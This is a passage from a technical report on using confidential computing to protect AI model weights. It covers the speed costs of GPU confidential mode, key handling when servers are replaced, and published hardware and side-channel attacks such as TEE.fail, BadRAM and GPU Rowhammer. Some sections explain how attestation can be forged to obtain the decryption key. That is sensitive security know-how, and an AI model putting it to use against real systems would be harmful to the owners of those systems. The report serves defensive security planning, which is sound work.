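A faster design would bring the network card inside the TEE. The card could use TDISP to prove its identity and firmware, and the GPU would then release data only to a card it had accepted. Alternatively, the GPU could encrypt data for the distant GPU before passing it to the card, so that the card never needed plaintext. In its May announcement, NVIDIA promised end-to-end network encryption for Vera Rubin but did not explain whether the GPU and network card share a protected boundary. Until NVIDIA documents such a path, it is safest to assume that confidential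 training across racks needs the slower route through the CPU.

### Replacing a server during a 10,000-GPU run

A training run on 1,250 Blackwell servers with eight GPUs each would lose three or four servers a day if each server failed once a year on average. The laboratory has to let each replacement join without giving the weights to an unauthorized server, and preferably without attesting the whole cluster again.

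| Part | New attestation? | New keys? |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement's CPU and virtual machine | Yes | A temporary key pair to receive the storage key |
| Its eight GPUs | Yes, all of them | New session keys with the driver |
| Its NVLink connections | Yes, as part of the server's configuration | New link keys inside the server |
| Its network connections | Other servers check its attestation result | New keys for each connection |
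| Saved checkpoints | No | The existing storage key, unless the laboratory suspects theft |
| The other 1,249 servers | No, if their virtual machines keep running | Only for connections to the replacement |

If each Blackwell GPU uses 44 session keys, as the H100 does, the replacement needs 352 for its eight GPUs alone. The driver creates these automatically, so the laboratory mainly has to check the reports and control access to the network and storage keys.

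The design of the network keys determines how far a failure spreads. If all the servers share one key, the laboratory should replace it everywhere whenever a server leaves, since that server may still have a copy. If each pair of servers has its own key, the remaining servers can delete the keys they shared with the one that left. A server needs at most 1,249 of these keys, and far fewer if it exchanges data with only a few others.

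The training software must also be able to restart without restarting its virtual machines. After a failure, many systems stop the whole job and load the last checkpoint. If they also create new virtual machines, all 10,000 GPUs need new sessions and must be attested again.

Resetting a failed server would destroy its GPUs' session keys, but a broken machine may not complete a reset, so technicians should cut its power before removing it. The laboratory should also cancel the server's network credentials and take its processors off the list of approved devices until it has checked the repaired machine.

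An operator who wants to steal the weights could deliberately cause a server to fail and offer a tampered-with replacement. Thousands of expensive GPUs may sit idle while the laboratory checks the new server, which creates pressure to approve it quickly. Keeping a few spare servers attested in advance would reduce that pressure. The key server could withhold the storage key until a spare joins the run, and release it only after receiving a fresh attestation report.

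On an NVL72 rack, the same failure might remove one tray with four GPUs while the other 68 remain connected. Whether those 68 need new NVLink keys depends on whether each pair of GPUs has its own key or the whole rack shares one. According to NVIDIA's notes for a later version of driver 580, the driver by default requires a GPU to reset when it moves between NVLink partitions (the groups into which an operator divides a rack). A spare GPU from another partition would therefore need a new session and a new attestation report before it received any weights.

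## What protection costs in speed

Measured throughput losses from confidential mode on the H100 range from almost nothing to 88%. The loss depends mostly on how much data crosses the GPU's boundary and how often, because computation inside the GPU is usually hardly affected. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on a B300 in confidential mode at 99.8% of its normal speed. The GPU's memory is unencrypted, so the GPU doesn't have to decrypt a weight each time it reads one. However, a separate memory test reached only 91% of normal speed.

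### Where the time goes

The first source of slowdown is encryption on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. One core can encrypt about 14 gigabytes a second, while the PCIe link can carry more than 50.

The bounce buffer also slows transfers, because data must be copied an extra time on its way to the GPU. Each transfer has a fixed set-up time too, so sending data in many small transfers takes much longer than sending it in one large one. Serving software normally hides this delay by letting the GPU compute while data moves. In confidential mode, a copy command that should return immediately blocks the program until the transfer finishes, and the GPU may sit idle.

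Starting work on the GPU is slower too. The CPU launches a long series of kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, and must send each launch command over an encrypted channel.

GPUs that share a model must repeatedly stop to combine their results. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% less NVLink bandwidth on B200s with encryption on, even though Blackwell has dedicated circuits for it. Small writes between GPUs took about four times as long.

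| Operation | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, B300 | 1,574 trillion operations a second | 1,570 trillion | Yin and Wang |
| Large copy from CPU to GPU, H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s | *PipeLLM* |
| Large copy from CPU to GPU, B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Kernel launch, B200 | 3.5 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| Small write to another GPU, B200 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Asad and Grunseid |

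A rough model of the extra time per step is

*Δt ≈ 12 µs × L + D(1/b′ − 1/b) + V(1/v′ − 1/v)*

where *L* is the number of kernel launches, *D* is the data that crosses PCIe and *V* is the data that crosses NVLink. The ordinary bandwidths of the two links are *b* and *v*, and *b′* and *v′* are the lower bandwidths in confidential mode. The model leaves out the set-up time of each copy and any change in how well transfers overlap with computation.

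Asad and Grunseid tested the first term with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B200, using the serving program vLLM. Each step produced one token for each of eight requests and needed about 185 launches, so the predicted delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and reduced throughput by a third. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when the server handles more requests together.

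Yin and Wang reached a different conclusion when they tested a larger Qwen model on a B300. They ruled out launches and traced almost the whole slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each of which took 44 times as long as usual. The two teams used different models and numbers of requests, so both may be right about the setup they tested. An engineer would have to profile a particular server to know which cause accounts for most of its slowdown.

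Faster GPUs make the relative loss larger, because they shorten the computation but not the delays at the boundary. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell GPUs and measured a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300.

### Inference on the H100

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) reports one of the early results for language models, from tests of three models on a single H100 with vLLM, one request at a time. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.6% for Phi-3 14B, with no measurable change for a compressed Llama 3.1 70B. The delay before the first token rose by 18–19% for the two smaller models.

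The result for the 70B model may understate the slowdown from protection. The model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a few extra milliseconds per token would not noticeably change its speed. A well-tuned server running the same model would spend less time computing each token and could lose a larger share of its speed.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar losses of 4.4–7.5% for Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Azure. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew, because the GPU did more computation per launch and transfer.

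A Mozilla team found larger losses on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. At a fixed request rate, throughput fell by 15% for Mistral 7B and 17.5% for Qwen3 30B. The team gives gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed. The team did not profile the system, so the reason for the larger losses is unknown.

The Mozilla tests also show why an average loss can mislead someone planning a service. With protection on, Qwen3 30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while throughput without protection kept rising until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. The team suggests starting with 15–25% spare capacity, then testing with real traffic.

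Protection reduces speed much more when the weights do not stay on the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between several models. Throughput was 45–70% higher in ordinary mode, so protection reduced it by 31–41%. *PipeLLM* describes a 66-billion-weight model that needed 132 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte H100. The server had to keep fetching weights from CPU memory, and protection reduced throughput by 83–88%.

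### Inference on Blackwell

The main Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Yin and Wang work at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Both companies sell confidential computing. NVIDIA tested its own hardware.

| Vendor test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Eight-GPU B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
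| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light fixed load | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, 128 requests at once | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 26B, a model with experts | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3 8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned software | About 3% |

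NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", which is near the top of its own results. The slowdown can also look smaller on a lightly loaded server than on a busy one, because a lightly loaded server has idle time to absorb the delays.

The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. Asad and Grunseid gave MiniMax-M2.7 prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs. Protection reduced speed by about 14% when the answers were 256 tokens long, but by about 3% when they were 2,048 tokens long. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data at once when reading a prompt, but little when writing each further token. A service that reads long documents and returns brief classifications is therefore likely to lose more speed than one that writes long reports.

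The vendors published some very poor results as well as good ones, which makes their explanation of the slowdown more believable. But a laboratory should test its own software before planning for a 1–3% loss of speed, because those figures depend on careful tuning.

### Why training can slow down more

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs add up their gradients at every step, an operation called an all-reduce.

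In the usual all-reduce method, *n* GPUs form a ring. They pass pieces of the gradients around it for *n* − 1 rounds to add them up, then for another *n* − 1 rounds to share the totals. Every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives in each round, so one all-reduce takes 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU. Training software splits the gradients into many all-reduces so that it can start sending before the whole calculation is done. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, needs 142 all-reduces per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 cryptographic operations per step.

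Lee and colleagues found that a training step on four GPUs took an average of 8.68 times as long with confidential computing as without it across six models. For GPT-2 XL, it took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight.

These slowdowns are far larger than those for inference partly because training moves more data. A single GPU running inference exchanges only inputs, commands and a few output tokens with the CPU, while data-parallel training sends gradients for the entire model at every step. GPT-2 XL was also an extreme case because each GPU processed only one example at a time, so it did little computation relative to the communication.

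The experiment's method probably matters even more. NVIDIA had not released a driver for encrypted multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. They checked these programs against an H100 in confidential mode, but a single GPU could not test encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their results are therefore a better guide to encryption in software than to encryption in Blackwell's dedicated circuits.

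On eight real B200s, Asad and Grunseid found much smaller slowdowns. A training step for a 41-billion-weight model took 13% longer, rising from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size slowed by 11%. With 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the first model's slowdown was 24%.

Training across servers could still be much slower, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the GPU and the network card. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential single-GPU virtual machines, compared with 40 gigabytes a second without protection. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on 139 racks, each GPU had to send 55 gigabytes per step. At those speeds, this would take about 18 seconds with protection, instead of 1.4. Newer systems may be faster, but neither training study used more than eight GPUs, so the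 slowdown for a frontier-scale run remains uncertain.

### Ways to recover the speed

Much of the slowdown comes from software designed for fast transfers. *PipeLLM* addresses servers that repeatedly move weights or intermediate results between CPU and GPU memory. Models use their layers in a fixed order, so the software can usually predict which block the GPU will need next and encrypt it while the GPU is working on the previous one.

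If the guess is wrong and the GPU needs another block first, the prepared ciphertext no longer matches the message counter. *PipeLLM* reorders requests where it can, or sends dummy messages to move the counter forward. It keeps the prepared ciphertext in private memory until it has confirmed the guess.

This reduced the loss from as much as 88% to less than 19.6% when weights did not fit on the GPU. When only intermediate results had to move, the loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%. Even when every prediction was wrong, performance fell by only 8.3%. However, the dummy messages may let the host learn when the model is swapping data, and the effect on security is unclear.

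Other remedies reduce the number of launches and transfers, or stop them from holding up the GPU:

| Change | Measured effect in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Record a whole step as one "CUDA graph" and launch it together | Slowdown in a synthetic test fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Let a separate CPU thread wait for output tokens | The main part of a software update that brought single-GPU losses from 34–39% to under 1% in most tests (Asad and Grunseid) |
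| Turn off vLLM's overlapping of steps | Recovered 57% of the lost throughput (Yin and Wang) |
| Combine gradients into larger transfers | Slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times (Lee and colleagues) |

Turning off overlap helps because overlap has no benefit in confidential mode but still takes time to arrange. Recording a whole step as one graph is harder in practice than in the test, because serving programs often split each step into many smaller graphs.

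Developers can also reduce the slowdown by splitting the model across fewer GPUs, if it fits on them. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much speed on four GPUs as on eight, and the four still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, because fewer GPUs had to combine results.

TEE-I/O, which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, would address the cause more directly. Tinfoil (2026), another vendor, expects it to solve the problem once software supports it, but *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper from October, describes the technology as not yet widely available. *PipeLLM* also raises the question of whether the CPU's encryption circuits can keep up with eight GPUs at once.

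Faster PCIe encryption would not remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for a whole Vera Rubin rack. The 10–18% loss of NVLink bandwidth on Blackwell is a good reason to test this vendor claim.

### Loading a terabyte of weights

The time to send a terabyte over one PCIe link is 1,000 gigabytes divided by the bandwidth. The table spreads the extra time over the period that the model then stays in service:

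| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time | Share of an hour | Share of a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, *PipeLLM* figures | 18 s | 172 s | 153 s | 4.3% | 0.025% |
| B300, one process, Yin and Wang figures | 18 s | 89 s | 71 s | 2.0% | 0.012% |
| B300, many processes, Yin and Wang figures | 18 s | 29 s | 11 s | 0.3% | 0.002% |

In practice, several GPUs would load their shares in parallel over separate links, which would shorten all these times. The calculation also assumes that storage can supply the data fast enough, and it leaves out the time for attestation. The loading delay is negligible for a service that runs for a week, but it matters more to a provider that starts and stops servers as demand changes.

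The loading software can affect loading time more than the encryption does. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load the 59-gibibyte GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 75 minutes. Their own loader used several secure channels in parallel and finished in 8.4 seconds, a rate at which a terabyte would take a little over two minutes.

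### Extra GPUs for a large fleet

If protection reduces throughput by a fraction *f*, a fleet of *N* GPUs must grow to *N/(1 − f)* to do the same work. With a 5% loss, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need 5,263 more. *Confidential LLM Inference* gives a price of about $30,000 per H100. At that price, the additional GPUs would cost about $158 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity.

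The fleet would need 1,523 more GPUs to make up for the 1.5% loss that Asad and Grunseid achieved on four B200s, but 53,846 more for a 35% loss, which was typical of their untuned single-GPU server. A laboratory with a fleet this size could therefore justify a large engineering team to tune its serving software.

In Asad and Grunseid's untuned Qwen3 8B test with 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode used about 29% more energy per token. The GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it was often idle, but it also produced 6,805 tokens a second instead of 11,137. Their claim that confidential mode does not increase energy use is therefore true only of the power each GPU draws.

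## Physical and side-channel attacks

Researchers have defeated confidential computing by exploiting software and firmware bugs, using side channels, and physically tampering with the machine. A side channel leaks information through a protected program's effects on shared hardware, such as timing, power use or the order of memory accesses. Chip makers usually fix the bugs, but they leave customers to defend against many side channels and most physical tampering.

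### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD both exclude attacks on the wires between the processor and its memory. Intel repeated in its October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*, that devices inserted there are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same attack because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, according to its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

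AMD also excludes many side channels. Its bulletins *TDXRay* and *SNPeek* respond to two research tools that let a host trace the activity of a confidential virtual machine. Both bulletins class the techniques as known and out of scope. The *TDXRay* bulletin advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data.

As noted earlier, NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether its protection covers eavesdropping interposers. Gu and colleagues treat probing the HBM as out of scope because the attempt would probably destroy the chip.

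GPU protection starts inside a confidential virtual machine, so NVIDIA's customers are also subject to the exclusions in AMD's or Intel's threat model. A vendor can still patch against an attack it excludes. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against an attack on its security processor that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates defence in depth because the attack fell outside the threat model. AMD could fix that flaw in firmware, but it cannot change the memory-encryption circuits of a finished processor.

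### Software attacks and side channels

Two attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's protection using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one of them, Fabricked, which targets the network that routes memory requests inside AMD's processors. The motherboard's firmware is supposed to lock the routing settings during start-up, but a malicious cloud provider can install firmware that skips this step. The provider can then use a second flaw to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats motherboard firmware as hostile, so AMD had promised protection against this kind of attack.

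The other attack, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracts a secret seed from the fuses of AMD's Milan processors. AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this seed and the version numbers of its firmware. Anyone who extracts the seed could therefore sign an attestation report for any firmware version, including the newest, and no update can replace the seed. NVIDIA supports Milan as a host for the H100, so a laboratory should consider refusing to release decryption keys to Milan machines.

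Side channels have so far threatened users' prompts more than model weights. TDXRay records which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine accesses. It recovered prompts from a single recording, because the software that divides text into tokens looks up different entries for different words. Ordinary matrix multiplication reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, so a similar recording could reveal a good deal about a model's structure, but not the weights themselves.

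Most published side-channel attacks on GPUs assume that the spy and the victim share a GPU. Confidential mode normally avoids this by giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine. *PAGE404* (2026) shows the risk of sharing on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU. A spy in one partition of the GPU could identify with 94% accuracy which of ten programs was running in another partition, when those programs used a particular type of memory allocation.

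Two cooperating programs could also send hidden messages between partitions at 8,500 bits a second, with a 1.5% error rate. That is almost ten times RAND's example limit on a server's output, but sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would still take about 30 years. A laboratory that runs researchers' code beside a valuable model should therefore not rely on GPU partitions to prevent leaks.

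### Attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and the CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before writing it there. For a block of data *P* at address *a*, current server processors in effect compute

*C = E_K(a, P)*

where the key *K* stays inside the CPU. Equal blocks at different addresses have different ciphertexts, but writing the same block to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of the recent physical attacks.

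BadRAM, an attack that European researchers disclosed in late 2024, alters a small configuration chip on the memory module. The processor reads this chip at start-up to learn how the module is arranged. False settings can make two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so a hostile host can reach protected data through an unprotected address. According to *When Memory Lies*, an attacker could then corrupt the ciphertext of an AMD confidential virtual machine or replace it with an older copy. SecurityWeek puts the equipment cost at $10.

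Intel's TDX and its server version of SGX already checked for such duplicate addresses at start-up, according to *Rogue Memory*. AMD responded with its own fix. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham bypassed these checks with Battering RAM. Their interposer sits between the processor and the memory module, and creates the duplicate addresses only after the machine has started. KU Leuven says the device costs less than €50 and leaves no trace.

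WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory-bus traffic. Its developers extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine they described as "in fully trusted status" (quoted in Briefly's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer*). Both Battering RAM and WireTap were limited to DDR4, an older type of memory.

The WireTap team then extended the method to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use, in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

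| Attack | Physical access | Equipment | Protection broken | What the attacker gained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Changed settings on a memory module | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Ability to corrupt and replay protected data | AMD issued a fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on a DDR4 module | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
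| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on a DDR4 module | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on a DDR5 module | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |

Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected too. Zen 5's newer Ciphertext Hiding feature stops host software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it did not stop TEE.fail, because the interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

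TEE.fail recovers keys by matching repeated ciphertexts. Some signing programs process a secret number a few bits at a time and use each group of bits to choose an entry from a small table. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can recognise which one the program reads, and so learn those bits.

Matching ciphertexts works much less well on the weights themselves. A 16-byte block of eight 16-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a table of known ciphertexts. An attacker would do better to steal a key that gives access to the whole model.

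### How TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues did not have to open or alter an NVIDIA GPU. They extracted the key that certifies a Xeon's attestation keys, and then used it to sign false CPU reports. They combined such a report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Applied to the key-release procedure described earlier, the attack would pass every check:

| What the key server checks | What the attacker supplies |
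|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU's report | A valid signature, made with the stolen key |
| Measurement of the virtual machine's software | The approved value, copied into the false report |
| Temporary public key | The attacker's own key |
| GPU's report | A genuine report from a GPU elsewhere |
| Nonce in both reports | The correct nonce, forwarded to the GPU and copied into the CPU's report |

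The key server would then encrypt the storage key so that the attacker could read it and use it to decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

The GPU's report would be true, but that GPU would not be in the machine receiving the key. The key server relies on approved software in the virtual machine to prevent this mismatch, but its only evidence that this software is running is the CPU report, which is false.

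The researchers demonstrated the problem on dstack, a tool from Phala for running applications in TDX. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE.

Revoking the GPU's certificate would not help much, because the attacker could use another genuine GPU. Intel could revoke the stolen key's certificate once it knew of the theft, but the key came from a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date. TEE-I/O gives the CPU a more secure connection to the GPU, but it would not solve the problem by itself, because a remote customer still learns about that connection from the CPU's report.

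### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks alter memory without physical access to the machine. A program that accesses some rows of memory cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Researchers have known of the effect on CPU memory for over a decade, and *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU.

GPUHammer found eight bit flips in an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and used such flips to make AI models less accurate. It found none in an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory.

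Later attacks could steal data as well as corrupt it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips on an A6000 to alter the page tables, which determine what memory a program can access. An unprivileged program could then read other programs' GPU memory, including cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It could also take over the host's operating system.

The attack worked with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC adds check bits that can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It can slow these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. The team found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

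NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is not enough on the A6000. With ECC off, the researchers produced 72,000–377,000 bit flips per gigabyte across four workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as the first attack. At that rate, several bits sometimes flip within one protected block. With ECC on, an attacker could still take over the host after about four days of preparation.

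None of these studies produced a bit flip in HBM. GPUThor tested one HBM card, an A30 with HBM2, and found no flips in it or in several newer cards with GDDR memory. The A30 and A100 are both from the generation before Hopper, so these results are only mildly reassuring about an H100 or B200.

GPUBreach cites NVIDIA's security notice as a sign that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chips, which could hide bit flips from researchers without preventing several at once. Nobody in these studies could attack data-centre HBM, but that does not show it is immune.

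Even a working Rowhammer attack on HBM would not immediately help a hostile cloud administrator, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and in confidential mode only programs in the customer's virtual machine can do that. The danger is greater for a laboratory that runs its researchers' code in a restricted area beside the weights, since the attack could let that code escape the restrictions.

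### Whether locked data centres are enough

A common reply to the memory attacks is that servers stand in locked, monitored buildings. This is a reasonable argument against outsiders, who would have to reach a memory module unnoticed. *TEE Anchor* accepts that well-guarded data centres resist these attacks better. TEE.fail also requires control of the host, so an operator can make it harder by not giving administrator accounts to the technicians who handle hardware.

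But a thief may not need to enter the building where the weights are, so guards there might not notice the attack. If a laboratory's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and send the key server a false report. They would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, both of which a remote intruder might obtain.

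A list of approved devices would prevent this if it covered CPUs. Chuang and colleagues suggest both such lists and checks on a machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre.

If only approved machines can receive the key, the case for relying on building security is strongest at a laboratory's own site. The laboratory can vet technicians, require two people for each repair and record every replacement part, so an outsider would probably have to recruit an employee to reach the hardware.

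On rented machines, the technicians work for the cloud provider, the party that confidential computing is supposed to exclude. TEE.fail therefore warns that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". Confidential computing still protects the weights from a remote intruder or an administrator who cannot touch the hardware, but not reliably from a provider whose administrators and technicians work together.

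If the machines are overseas, the local government could order the provider to cooperate. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard. A state could also tamper with a memory module before delivery, when the data centre's guards cannot protect it. A module altered for a BadRAM attack can look normal because only the settings on its configuration chip have changed. Large fleets constantly need replacement parts, which gives such an attacker many chances.

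Nertney and Mandakolathur also consider restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks insufficient for the highest level of trust. They propose verifying the hardware and firmware, but that verification relies on attestation keys that the TEE.fail attack can extract.

### Stronger memory protection

Processors could prevent the matching of ciphertexts by including a version number *v* that changes at every write:

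*C = E_K(a, v, P)*

The same data would then produce a new ciphertext each time. Intel's older SGX for personal computers worked this way, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted this kind of attack. Encryption alone would not reveal tampering, so the processor would also store an integrity tag,

*t = MAC_K′(a, v, C)*

where *MAC* computes the tag with a second secret key, *K′*. If an attacker altered the ciphertext or moved it to another address, the tag would no longer match.

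An attacker could still restore an old ciphertext together with its old tag and version number. To prevent this, the processor must check that the version number is current. It cannot keep billions of version numbers on the chip, so it stores most of them in ordinary memory and protects them with a tree of further tags, only the top of which has to stay on the chip.

This protection adds more overhead as memory grows. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each level, 512 megabytes of memory need a tree of eight levels, and a terabyte needs twelve. The processor may have to check several levels each time it reads a block. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the older protection when it expanded encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

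| Measure | What it would stop |
|---|---|
| Check for duplicate addresses at start-up | BadRAM, but not an interposer that becomes active later |
| New ciphertext at every write | The matching of ciphertexts in WireTap and TEE.fail |
| Integrity tags | Altered or relocated data |
| Protected version numbers | Replay of old data |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Installation of an interposer, if the sensors detect it |

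Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot update the encryption engine in current CPUs, so customers will need new processors for the second, third and fourth measures.

GPUs with HBM are less exposed to these interposers because their memory is inside the chip package, which has no slot where an attacker could insert a device. According to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA encrypts traffic to the memory of its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which is outside the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100 also encrypts its HBM, but a laboratory should confirm this with NVIDIA before relying on it.

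A tamper-responsive enclosure would protect existing hardware too. It surrounds the electronics with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and erases the keys if someone cuts or opens it. Banks already use small devices with this protection to store cryptographic keys. An AI server is harder to protect because the enclosure has to cover the CPU and its memory as well as the GPUs, and still let out a lot of heat. It also has to wipe the HBM or cut its power, because the weights are unencrypted there and erasing the keys wouldn't remove them.

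Repairs would add to the difficulty. In the earlier example of a 10,000-GPU training run, three or four servers failed each day. Technicians would have to open the failed servers' enclosures, replace the parts and reseal them. The laboratory would have to inspect each server before sealing, because the sensors cannot detect an interposer that is already inside.

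## Which other chips and services offer protection

Protecting a model on NVIDIA's GPUs does little good if the lab also runs it on unprotected chips, because a thief needs only one copy. By November 2025, Anthropic was training and serving its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. OpenAI had agreed to start using AMD and Broadcom chips as well in 2026.

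### Google's TPUs

Google has two designs for protecting work on its TPUs. The older one runs Gemini models for Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data from phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes this design as a "hardened TPU platform" with security "comparable to a typical TEE". Google introduced it with Trillium, its sixth TPU generation. Administrators can't log in to these machines or run commands on them. Each machine gets its credentials only after it passes attestation, which starts from Google's Titan security chip.

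Google makes the hardware, compares the results with reference values that it keeps internal, and acts on the outcome. That may be enough to protect Gemini's weights, because Google owns them and decides which machines may have them. But it would not give another laboratory an independent way to check a rented TPU.

Google announced the newer design, the TPU 8tx, on 9 November 2026 for outside customers. It pairs an existing TPU with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes how AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. This sounds like TEE-I/O, which AMD calls SEV-TIO.

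AMD calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). AMD says the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU computes. It is unclear whether "in transit" includes the links between TPUs, which matters for any model too big for one chip's 216 gigabytes of memory.

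Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Google has not published important security details, according to TechRadar, and its documentation still says that customers cannot attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google intends the 8tx mainly for inference and smaller-scale training, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026), so it may not suit a frontier training run.

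Google has not explained why it chose AMD's processor over its own, the Axion. TechRadar suggests that Google's audited confidential software runs only on Intel and AMD machines. A simpler reason may be that Axion has the same Arm cores as NVIDIA's Grace, so it can't run Arm's confidential virtual machines either.

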